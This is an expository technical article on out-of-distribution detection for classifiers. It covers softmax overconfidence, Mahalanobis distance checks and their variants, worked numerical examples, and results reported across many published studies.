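# Out-of-distribution detection by distance or density in latent space, and the confident errors it misses

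## Why a model can be confident about an input unlike its training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the same source are called in-distribution (ID). An ordinary classifier has no way to reject an OOD input. A network that sorts skin photographs into benign and malignant will give a photograph of a bicycle one of those two labels, possibly with high probability.

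The usual safeguard is a check that runs beside the model and holds back suspicious inputs, so that a person can review them or the system can fall back on a safe default. Many of these checks use the network's internal representation of the input. They measure how far it lies from the representations of the training data, or how densely the training data fill the region around it. Such checks are called post-hoc because engineers can add them to a finished model without retraining it. Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++* that this matters in practice because the best results tend to come from models pretrained on very large datasets, and retraining those models is rarely feasible.

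### From features to confidence

A classifier of this kind works in three steps. A feature extractor, which is most of the network, turns the input into a vector z of numbers called features, often several hundred or a thousand of them. The space these vectors lie in is the latent space. A linear layer then computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, by taking a weighted sum of the features and adding a constant, so the logit of class k is wₖ·z + bₖ. Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of these exponentials. The highest probability is the model's confidence.

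If two classes have logits 2 and 0, softmax gives the first class a probability of e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. Multiplying both logits by five, to 10 and 0, leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises its probability to 0.99995.

Because the last layer is linear, a feature vector five times as long produces logits five times as large (ignoring the constants bₖ). An input can therefore reach a confidence of 0.99995 if its feature vector is unusually long and points in a familiar direction. Confidence depends on how far the features lie from the boundary between classes, and that distance has no limit. The softmax formula has no term for how far the features lie from the training data.

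*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network that classifies handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the exponential in the softmax function, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

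### Far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that for a large class of networks, confidence approaches 100% along almost any direction leading away from the data. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V and the vector a depend only on the region.

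Multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that it moves outward along a ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot come back to it. There are finitely many of them, so the ray must at some point enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the logits of classes k and l is

α (vₖ − vₗ)·x + (aₖ − aₗ),

where vₖ and vₗ are rows of V. The second term is fixed and the first grows in proportion to α. Whichever class has the largest v·x pulls ahead of all the others without limit, and its probability tends to 1. The argument breaks down only if two classes tie exactly along the ray or if two rows of V are identical, and Hein and colleagues think the latter hardly ever happens in a normally trained network. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way of tempering overconfident models, does not help, since the gap still grows without limit.

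This behaviour depends on the classifier's architecture. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bump-shaped functions centred on the training points. Far from the data, these functions are all close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the model assigns almost the same probability to every class.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image cannot be scaled up forever. Hein and colleagues tested the idea on images by scaling up noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the scaled images had impossible pixel values. But when Hein and colleagues forced the pixels back into the valid range, the networks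 still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images for each of four training sets.

Many newer networks include layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such step keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input lies from the training data. The proof covers networks that predict a number by minimising squared error. Bounded outputs also don't guarantee low confidence, since in a two-class classifier a gap of 10 between the logits gives one class a probability of 0.99995.

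In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) noted that "far from the training data" in Hein's theorem means a magnified input, whereas in practice people mostly worry about unfamiliar images with ordinary pixel values. Confidence tends to fall on such images. The later layers of a network filter for the patterns that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of those patterns, or contains them in odd combinations, so its feature vector is shorter and its logits are smaller. This reverses the earlier scaling example, since halving the logits 2 and 0 lowers confidence from 0.88 to 0.73.

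### Two measures of a check

So confidence carries some information about familiarity, and the question becomes how much. Researchers mostly answer it with two numbers.

The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the check scores a randomly drawn OOD input as more unusual than a randomly drawn ID input. Guessing gives 0.5 (50%) and perfect separation gives 1 (100%). A value below 0.5 means the check tends to score the ID input as more unusual.

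AUROC involves no threshold, but a working system needs one. FPR@95 measures performance at the threshold where the check accepts 95% of ID inputs. As *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* and most later work use the term, it is the share of OOD inputs that the check also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better.

A detector can have a good AUROC and still have a very high FPR@95. When Hein and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network on photographs of house numbers, its confidence separated them from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.85. But the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

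Pearce and colleagues found that plain softmax confidence had an AUROC of 75% to 99% across common image tests, much better than its reputation suggests. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results using FPR@95. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the rate averaged over 60% for confidence and similar scores computed from the logits.

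Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and then tested them on photographs with rulers. They also edited the ruler out of each test image to compare the model's output with and without it, and found that the ruler sometimes raised the model's confidence. In one of their networks, confidence had an AUROC of 49.3% for telling ruler images from ordinary ones, which is no better than chance.

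*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) reports a starker case in a model that names surgical instruments in video of gall-bladder operations. When the model labelled familiar frames "grasper", its average confidence was 79.07%. When it gave the same label to frames from robotic surgery on pigs' kidneys, which showed instruments absent from its training data, its average confidence was 94.04%. The checks that rely on the model's output had an average AUROC of 33.71% on the robotic frames, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

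### Measuring distance instead

Li and colleagues describe the difficulty as a mismatch of questions. Confidence reflects how sure the model is about which of its known labels to assign, but not whether the input belongs with the training data. A natural way to check this is to compare features directly, by running the training data through the network, storing or summarising the resulting feature vectors, and measuring how far a new input's features lie from them. One common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from a mean in units of the data's spread.

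In the scaling example, suppose the training images of the first class have features close to some vector z, which gives logits of 2 and 0. An input with features 5z gets a confidence of 0.99995. Its features are also four times the length of z away from that class's usual features, so a distance check should reject it.

Pearce and colleagues worked out the geometry more generally. Confidence flags an OOD input at the 95% threshold only if the input's features are closer to a class boundary than those of 95% of the training data, whereas a density estimate flags any input whose features fall outside the training clusters. Density usually flags the inputs that confidence flags, but it also flags the many inputs that are far from both the clusters and the boundaries, which confidence misses.

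Distance-based detection assumes that unfamiliar inputs produce unfamiliar features. A network that has only learned to tell cars from trucks may have no features that distinguish a dog from either, in which case measuring distance between features can't show that the dog is unfamiliar.

### Ways of being unfamiliar

Inputs can differ from the training data in two main ways. Covariate shift changes how the input looks, but its correct label is still one the model was trained to predict. Semantic shift means the input belongs to a class the model was not trained on. Gutbrod and colleagues created examples of both for a network that classifies brain scans as healthy or showing Alzheimer's disease. MRI scans from a scanner model missing from the training data are a covariate shift, because the patients are still either healthy or have Alzheimer's. Scans that show stroke lesions are a semantic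 shift, because neither label describes them.

According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most researchers in the field use "out-of-distribution" to mean only semantic shift, where an input belongs to a class absent from the training data. That definition is too narrow for a hospital, where a new scanner or a ruler in the image may be the more likely problem.

OOD inputs are also called near-OOD or far-OOD, depending on how closely they resemble the training data. For the Alzheimer's classifier, a brain scan with a stroke lesion is near-OOD and an MRI scan of the heart or abdomen is far-OOD.

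Studies draw the line between near-OOD and far-OOD differently. Gutbrod and colleagues count CT scans of the same patients' brains as near-OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reserves near-OOD for unseen classes within one dataset and treats a change of imaging technique as far-OOD, so those CT scans would probably count as far-OOD under its definition. Near-OOD inputs are also not always hard to detect. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that a Mahalanobis check on a skin-lesion classifier detected red ink, which resembles the lesions, much better than black ink, which does not.

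### Familiar or not, right or wrong

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that the field has too often treated an unfamiliar input as a stand-in for a wrong answer. An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the model's answer can be right or wrong, which gives four cases. The table illustrates them with invented examples for the Alzheimer's classifier.

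| Input | Prediction | Example | What a perfect distance check does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar (ID) | Right | Healthy brain, usual scanner; model answers "healthy" | Accepts it |
| Familiar (ID) | Wrong | Alzheimer's, usual scanner; model answers "healthy" | Accepts it, and the error goes through |
| Unfamiliar (OOD) | Right | Healthy brain, new scanner; model answers "healthy" | Rejects it: a false alarm |
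| Unfamiliar (OOD) | Wrong | Stroke lesion; model answers "healthy" | Rejects it and stops the error |

A distance check is meant to flag both kinds of unfamiliar input, regardless of the model's answer. Even a perfect check would miss errors on familiar inputs, because those inputs are close to the training data.

Under covariate shift, a model can be right about a very large number of unfamiliar inputs, whereas under semantic shift it can't be right about any, because it has no correct label to give. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. If a check treated all the images at the first step as OOD and rejected them, it would discard about four right answers for every wrong one.

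For this reason, Guérin and colleagues want to judge checks by the wrong predictions they stop. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) make much the same case in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Failure detection means ranking or flagging predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, whatever the cause. According to *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024), a good failure detector accepts right answers on both familiar and covariate-shifted inputs, and rejects every wrong answer and every input from a new class.

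Which check looks best depends on whether the goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested distance and confidence checks on both tasks, using breast ultrasound images in which the unfamiliar element was a written annotation. In one network, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 77.1% for finding the annotated images, against 55.8% for confidence. Confidence was better at telling wrong diagnoses from right ones, with an AUROC of 66.3% against 52.7% for distance. Jaeger and colleagues compared many more methods over a wide range of shifts and found that plain softmax confidence was the best failure detector overall.

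There is still a decent argument for rejecting some unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right. Anthony and Kamnitsas found images that the model diagnosed correctly until they edited out an artefact. Failure detection counts those diagnoses as successes, although the model would get such cases wrong once the artefact stopped coinciding with the correct diagnosis.

When a model makes a confident error on a familiar input, the input's features lie among the training features and the softmax probability is high, so neither score distinguishes the error from a correct prediction.

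## Computing a Mahalanobis distance step by step

The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced his distance in 1936, prompted by the problem of comparing skull measurements. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied it to the features of a trained classifier, and many later distance checks start from that procedure.

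### The procedure

The first four steps happen once, after training. The fifth happens for every new input.

1. Run every training input through the finished network and store its feature vector zᵢ with its label yᵢ.
2. Average the feature vectors of each class. The mean of class k is μₖ = (1/Nₖ) Σ zᵢ, where the sum runs over the Nₖ inputs with label k.
3. Subtract from each feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix from all N differences: S = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − μ(yᵢ))(zᵢ − μ(yᵢ))ᵀ.
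4. Invert S.
5. For a new input with features z, compute the squared distance to each class mean, Dₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μₖ), and keep the smallest, D(z) = minₖ Dₖ(z).

The check rejects the input if D(z) is above a threshold. The minimum runs over all classes, so the nearest mean may belong to a class other than the one the model predicts. Once S⁻¹ and the class means are in memory, the check can run without the training data.

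A covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Its effect on the distance is easiest to see along its principal directions, which are perpendicular directions along which the training features are uncorrelated. Let λⱼ be the variance along direction j, and let lⱼ be how far z lies from the class mean along that direction. With d features, the squared distance is

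Dₖ(z) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_d²/λ_d.

Each term is a squared number of standard deviations. Moving one unit away from the mean adds 1 to the score along a direction with variance 1, but 100 along a direction with variance 0.01. The distance is therefore very sensitive to small movements in directions where the training data hardly vary.

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) applies this procedure to the individual objects that a detector finds in an image. The method groups them by the detector's predicted classes because it doesn't use human labels.

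### Where the formula comes from

Gaussian discriminant analysis is an old way to build a classifier. It models the features of each class as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and works out which cloud a new point probably came from. If all the clouds share the covariance S, the density of class k at z is proportional to exp(−Dₖ(z)/2), so the nearest class mean is also the class with the highest density. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class k is proportional to βₖ exp(−Dₖ(z)/2), where βₖ is that class's share of the data. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

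Dₖ(z) = zᵀS⁻¹z − 2μₖᵀS⁻¹z + μₖᵀS⁻¹μₖ.

The term zᵀS⁻¹z is the same for every class, so it cancels when we normalize the probabilities to sum to one. The remaining terms are linear in z, so the result is exactly a softmax classifier with weights wₖ = S⁻¹μₖ and constants bₖ = −½μₖᵀS⁻¹μₖ + log βₖ.

The Mahalanobis distance includes a term that grows without limit as z moves far away in any direction, but this term cancels out when softmax confidence is computed.

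Lee and colleagues inferred that the features of a network trained with softmax might form Gaussian clusters with a shared covariance. The derivation shows only that Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier, which can also work well on features that are distributed quite differently. As evidence, Lee and colleagues assigned test images to the nearest class mean and matched the accuracy of the original softmax layer on three image datasets. This shows that the means and covariance separate the known classes well, but it is weaker evidence about how density falls off away from those classes.

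Two papers give reasons to doubt that all classes share one covariance matrix. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the assumption implausible because a softmax layer compares features largely by their direction, so each class tends to stretch out from the origin in its own direction. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, found that the covariance matrices of all 1,000 ImageNet classes in one network differed by more than sampling noise would explain. Müller and Hein's method first rescales every feature vector to the same length, which helps the features fit the Gaussian assumption, according to *MahaVar* (2026).

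If the Gaussian model held, it would also give the scores a natural scale. With d features, the squared distance of an ID input from its own class mean would follow a chi-squared distribution with mean d and variance 2d. For 1,024 features, the mean is 1,024 and the standard deviation is about 45, so a score of 1,000 is ordinary. An input that lies five standard deviations out along one principal direction gets only about 25 added to its score. That is roughly half the score's standard deviation, so the check could easily miss it.

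### A worked example

Suppose a network has two features and two equally common Gaussian classes, with means (0, 0) and (4, 0). The classes share a diagonal covariance with variances 1 and 0.04, so the standard deviations are 1 and 0.2. The check uses a threshold of 5.99 because 95% of the points in each class have a squared Mahalanobis distance below that from the class mean. The classifier's softmax outputs are the class probabilities implied by the two Gaussians.

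| Features | Squared distance to (0, 0) | Squared distance to (4, 0) | Distance check | Classifier's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, 1) | 25.25 | 37.25 | Rejects | 99.8% |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | Accepts | 50% |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.29 | 14.69 | Accepts | 99.9% |

For the point (0.5, 1), the squared distance to (0, 0) is 0.5²/1 + 1²/0.04 = 0.25 + 25 = 25.25. Almost all of it comes from the second feature, which is five standard deviations from its mean. The classifier's weights for the two classes are (0, 0) and (4, 0), so the second feature has no effect on the logits, which differ by 6. The classifier's confidence is therefore 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or 99.8%, which is the kind of confident error the distance check is meant to stop.

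The point (2, 0) lies halfway between the classes, two standard deviations from each. The distance check accepts it, but the classifier's confidence is as low as it can be with two classes. The point could be an ordinary ambiguous input or an input from a new class that shares some traits with both, and in either case the low confidence is a better warning than the distance.

The point (0.2, 0.1) passes both checks easily. If it came from a class that was not in the training data, neither score would detect this, because its features are typical of the class centred on (0, 0).

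### Which directions do the detecting

The point (0.5, 1) is a simplified example of what Kamoi and Kobayashi found in a real network. They sorted the principal directions of a CIFAR-10 classifier's 512 features by variance. A classifier using only the top nine directions was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512, while one using only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate.

The pattern was reversed for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. The distance computed from only the 503 low-variance directions reached an AUROC of 94.1%, about the same as the full distance, while the nine highest-variance directions reached 88.1%. The distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, without class labels, also did about as well as the full distance, with 93.9%. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the method relies mainly on information the classifier hardly uses, and that Lee and colleagues'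 explanation in terms of the classifier's own probabilities is mistaken.

The method therefore depends heavily on the directions with the smallest variances. Their terms lⱼ²/λⱼ are hard to estimate because an error in a small λⱼ has a large effect on them.

### Too few samples

With 1,024 features, S has 524,800 distinct entries to estimate. If there are fewer training inputs than features, S has no inverse, because the training features don't vary along some directions and the formula would divide by zero there. Software can substitute a pseudoinverse, which leaves those directions out, but the resulting distances may be poor.

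Even with more inputs than features, the estimated covariance can distort distances. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) drew 5,000 training points from a Gaussian with 2,000 dimensions, roughly matching the numbers for one CIFAR-10 class in a large network. Under the true covariance, new points from the same Gaussian would lie at an unsquared distance of about 45. Under the estimated covariance, new points lay much farther out than the training points, and Maciejewski and colleagues judged that an OOD point would stand out only beyond a distance of 62. With 20,000 training points, that threshold fell to 50. In a related simulation with two classes of 1,000 points each, the AUROC dropped to about 50%.

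The same thing happens with real networks. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared the Mahalanobis distance with ODIN, which divides the logits by a constant and slightly alters the input before computing the confidence. With full training sets, the distance had the better AUROC on 12 of 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. With a tenth of the training data, it did better on only 3, which Tajwar and colleagues attributed to the covariance estimate. Lee and colleagues had reported that their Mahalanobis method still worked well with small training sets. Tajwar and colleagues used only the last layer's features and did no tuning on OOD images, which may explain some of the disagreement.

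Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, showed that estimating the covariance from too few examples can make the distance much worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They trained a language model to classify users' requests to a chatbot, with five examples per class, and computed the distance in its 768 features. When they estimated the covariance from those 60 training examples, the AUROC for detecting unknown kinds of request was 85.0%. With the same network and features, but a covariance estimated from about 30,000 examples, it rose to 98.9%. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples.

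Thirty thousand extra examples are rarely available, and a common remedy is shrinkage. It mixes the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix that has equal variance in every direction:

S_shrunk = (1 − α) S + α (t/d) I,

where t is the sum of the variances, d is the number of features, I is the identity matrix and α is between 0 and 1. This raises the smallest variances, so every direction has some variance and the matrix has an inverse. In the worked example, α = 0.1 changes the two variances from 1 and 0.04 to 0.952 and 0.088. The score of (0.5, 1) falls from 25.25 to 11.6, which is still well above the threshold.

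With α = 0.1, Talur and colleagues raised the AUROC on the chatbot task from 85.1% to 94.4% using only the five examples per class. The Ledoit–Wolf formula, which computes a suitable α from the data, reached 94.3%. Setting the off-diagonal entries to zero, so that the distance ignores correlations, gave 93.9%. On a larger task with 1,500 training examples, shrinkage made no difference.

Engineers can also reduce the number of features by keeping only the principal directions with the most variance. *ReMaD* (2026) does this on the grounds that the rest are mostly noise, which the Mahalanobis distance would magnify. But Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the low-variance directions contributed most to detecting house numbers. In the worked example, dropping the second feature lowers the score of (0.5, 1) to 0.25, so the check accepts it. Discarding directions is therefore a guess that unfamiliar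 inputs will differ from the training data along the directions that are kept.

Outliers in the training set can also distort the covariance. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the matrix to counter this, which raised the average near-OOD AUROC on one set of image tests from 68.8% to 79.8%.

Giving each class its own covariance avoids the doubtful assumption that they are all alike, but leaves less data for each estimate. Linderman and colleagues tried a compromise in which each class has its own covariance, but the estimate also draws on data from the other classes. Near-OOD AUROC rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 89.8% to 90.6%, but fell from about 80% to 70.7% on ImageNet. When they ignored correlations between features, separate covariances did a little better than a shared one on ImageNet's near-OOD images, with an AUROC of up to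 81.0%. Maciejewski and colleagues compared shared, separate and diagonal covariances, along with plain Euclidean distance, on two networks, and no version was best in every case.

### The relative distance

The plain distance often does badly on near-OOD inputs. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, using a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. Along the 120 directions with the most variance, the OOD images were clearly farther from the class means than the ID images. Along the remaining directions, the two groups were about equally far away. Those directions still added a large amount to every score, and variation in that amount obscured the difference along the first 120.

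Their remedy is to subtract a second distance. Fit one Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the labels, with mean μ₀ and covariance S₀. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

R(z) = minₖ Dₖ(z) − D₀(z), where D₀(z) = (z − μ₀)ᵀ S₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀).

Up to a constant, this is minus twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It compares how well the input fits the closest class with how well it fits the training data as a whole. In directions where the class means are nearly the same, the two Gaussians are too, so their contributions mostly cancel. In the CIFAR-100 network, using this score raised the AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%.

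Linderman and colleagues give the score a second justification. They show that the relative distance closely tracks the odds that an input belongs to a known class, under a statistical model that always gives new classes some probability. The result assumes that the classes share a covariance, that each has plenty of data, and that their means are far apart compared with the spread within each class.

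The subtraction can hide an outlier, as the worked example shows. The training data as a whole have mean (2, 0). The variance of the first feature is now 5 (1 within the classes plus 4 between them), while that of the second is still 0.04. For the point (0.5, 1), D₀ is 1.5²/5 + 1²/0.04 = 25.45, so the relative distance is 25.25 − 25.45 = −0.2. The second feature, which had exposed this point as an outlier, adds 25 to both distances and so cancels out.

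For (2, 0), D₀ is zero and the relative distance stays at 4. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID points on the new scale would be about 2.6, so the check now accepts (0.5, 1) and rejects (2, 0), reversing both verdicts. The point (0.2, 0.1) scores −0.6 and still passes. The relative distance does not simply measure the classifier's confidence, since a point at (−10, 0) scores 71.2 and is firmly rejected even though the classifier is almost certain about it.

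In practice, the benefit depends heavily on the network. Ren and colleagues report these AUROCs for near-OOD tests:

| Network and test | Plain distance | Relative distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained from scratch, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| Trained from scratch, DNA from unknown bacteria | 53.1% | 69.0% |
| Pretrained language model, unknown chatbot requests | 75.5% | 92.0% |
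| Same language model after fine-tuning | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.1% |

Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning, meaning further training on the ID task, removes most of the directions that don't help to separate classes, so the subtraction has little left to correct. The DNA task was an exception, with a gain of 16 points even after fine-tuning. Between two points in training from scratch on that task, the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%.

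Linderman and colleagues' later comparison also found mixed results. On near-OOD images for a CIFAR-100 network, the plain distance had an AUROC of 58.9% and the relative distance 80.2%, about the same as softmax confidence (80.3%). For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the relative distance scored about one point higher than the plain distance on near-OOD images and the same on far-OOD images.

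### Perturbing the input and weighting the layers

Lee and colleagues' full method has two more parts. Before the final scoring, it changes every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction brings the features closer to the nearest class mean:

x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ D),

where ∇ₓ D is the gradient of the distance with respect to the pixels. The features of the altered image x̂ then give the score. ODIN uses a similar step to raise softmax confidence. It helps because the change tends to improve the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images, which widens the gap between them.

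The method also computes a distance at several layers of the network, each with its own means and covariance, and takes a weighted sum of the distances. To choose the weights, Lee and colleagues trained a logistic regression to separate ID from OOD images, using a validation set with 1,000 images of each kind. They used the same set to choose ε.

These were the results for a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers:

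| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 89.88% | 67.53% |
| ODIN | 96.65% | 13.45% |
| Distance, last layer only | 93.92% | 45.49% |
| Distance with perturbation | 98.30% | 7.74% |
| Distance with layer weighting | 98.37% | 8.55% |
| Distance with both | 99.14% | 3.58% |

In 2018 these were the best results available. But the distance alone did much worse than ODIN, and it beat ODIN only when combined with the tuned parts. The 1,000 OOD images used for tuning came from the same dataset as the OOD test images. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, point out that both methods had separate tuned values for each OOD dataset. A deployed system can't be tuned this way, because nobody knows in advance what kind of unfamiliar input it will receive. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) warns that such tuning can make performance estimates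 too optimistic.

Kamoi and Kobayashi measured how much the choice of OOD tuning set could matter. For a CIFAR-100 network, the full method had an AUROC of 98.2% on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, when they tuned it on LSUN images, but only 43.4%, which is worse than guessing, when they tuned it on images of house numbers. Tuning it on small ImageNet photographs gave 98.4% on LSUN. For networks trained on house numbers, AUROC fell very little whichever OOD set they used for tuning.

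Lee and colleagues had anticipated the problem and also tried tuning on adversarial examples, which are ID images altered to fool the network, instead of OOD images. Most results barely changed, but for the same kind of CIFAR-100 network the AUROC on LSUN fell from 98.2% to 82.3%. That was still better than softmax confidence, at 75.8%. Hsu and colleagues avoided tuning on OOD images by giving every layer the same weight and choosing ε from ID images alone.

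Published results for "the Mahalanobis method" can refer to different versions of it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark, lists the single-layer distance as MDS, the multi-layer version as MDSEns and the relative distance as RMDS. The single-layer version is the easiest to reproduce, and it can do well without OOD tuning. Tajwar and colleagues found that, with full training sets, it beat softmax confidence on 14 of their 16 dataset pairs.

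## Choosing the model, the layer and the scaling of the features

The plain Mahalanobis formula has no settings to adjust, but its results vary widely with the features used. Müller and Hein applied the single-layer version to 44 networks that classify ImageNet photographs and tested each on five sets of OOD images. The average FPR@95 was 19.7% for the best network and 95.5% for the worst, about what random guessing would give.

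Accuracy on the original task doesn't explain the gap. SwinV2-B, a vision transformer that classifies 87.1% of ImageNet test images correctly, had an FPR@95 of 58.2% on NINCO, a set of OOD photographs cleared of anything that belongs to an ImageNet class. Another vision transformer, ViT-B16, had an accuracy of 84.5% and an FPR@95 of 31.3%.

### Feature vectors of very different lengths

Müller and Hein trace much of the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. A vector's squared length is the sum of its squared features. If the features of class k followed a Gaussian whose variance is spread over hundreds of directions, the random variation in that sum would largely cancel out. Nearly every input in the class would then have a squared length close to

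tr(S) + ‖μₖ‖²,

which is the total variance plus the squared length of the class mean. When Müller and Hein drew artificial vectors from the fitted Gaussians, the lengths did vary very little. The real lengths in SwinV2-B varied far more, both between classes and within them, and some were extreme. In ViT-B16 they behaved roughly as the Gaussian predicts.

The score depends heavily on the length of the feature vector. In any direction where the class means are close to zero, doubling the vector quadruples its contribution to the squared distance, and halving it cuts the contribution to a quarter. Müller and Hein rescaled the SwinV2-B features of the OOD images, taken from NINCO, and left the ID features unchanged. The check rejected every OOD image when they doubled the vectors, and accepted every one when they halved the vectors or shrank them to zero.

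In SwinV2-B, a vector of zeros scores below the threshold and so passes as a familiar photograph. The network has 1,024 features, so ordinary variation alone gives a training input an average squared distance of 1,024 from its own class mean. A vector of zeros has none of that variation, so its score is just the squared distance from the origin to the nearest class mean.

Real inputs can have the same problem. An all-black or single-colour image activates a network only weakly, so its feature vector is often short. Müller and Hein ran an existing set of 17 tests made of such images and various kinds of noise. A check fails a test if it accepts at least 10% of the images. The plain distance failed 10 of the tests on SwinV2-B and 14 on a vision transformer pretrained to match images with captions.

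### Dividing by the length

Mahalanobis++ fixes this by first dividing every feature vector by its length, ẑ = z/‖z‖. It computes the class means and the covariance from the rescaled training vectors, and it rescales each new input's feature vector in the same way. The rest of the procedure is unchanged.

Dividing features by their length discards information that a distance check can use. In the earlier scaling example, the check could catch the overconfident input with features 5z because 5z lies far from z. After the division, 5z and z are the same vector, so the check accepts the input. Long vectors also occur in practice. Müller and Hein found that natural OOD photographs often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet images did, while noise tended to have shorter ones.

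On real test sets, the trade is usually worth making. The table gives FPR@95 before and after rescaling.

| Network | Five OOD sets, plain | Five OOD sets, rescaled | NINCO, plain | NINCO, rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 44 networks | 42.5% | 34.9% | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ResNet50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% | 98.3% | 59.6% |
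| ResNet50, ordinary training | 49.5% | 52.0% | 69.9% | 61.0% |
| ViT-B16, "augreg" training | 25.7% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-L16, "augreg" training | 21.0% | 23.9% | 24.2% | 28.9% |

Rescaling improved average performance across the five sets for 41 of the 44 networks, and the last three rows show the exceptions. Augreg is a carefully tuned recipe of image augmentation and regularisation. Networks trained with it on a large dataset and then fine-tuned on ImageNet already have feature vectors of similar length, so rescaling has little to correct. For ResNet50, a convolutional network, rescaling lowered FPR@95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD images but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD images, so whether it helps depends on which kind of input matters more.

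The results on the noise tests are good overall but vary between networks. For three networks that Müller and Hein highlight, including SwinV2-B, the number of failed tests fell from 5, 10 and 14 to zero. Across all 39 networks in their full results, the number that passed every test rose from 4 to 19. Some networks barely changed. One went from 16 failures to 15, and another from 14 to 15. Of the 20 networks that still failed at least one test, 16 had been trained on ImageNet alone.

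### Choosing the network

Pretraining on more data helped in most of their comparisons. With rescaled features, the large version of ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, had an average FPR@95 of 36.2% when trained on ImageNet alone and 18.8% when first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. For SwinV2-B, the averages were 40.1% and 26.7%. Some of this gain may come from overlap, since a collection that broad probably contains some of the objects that count as OOD in the tests.

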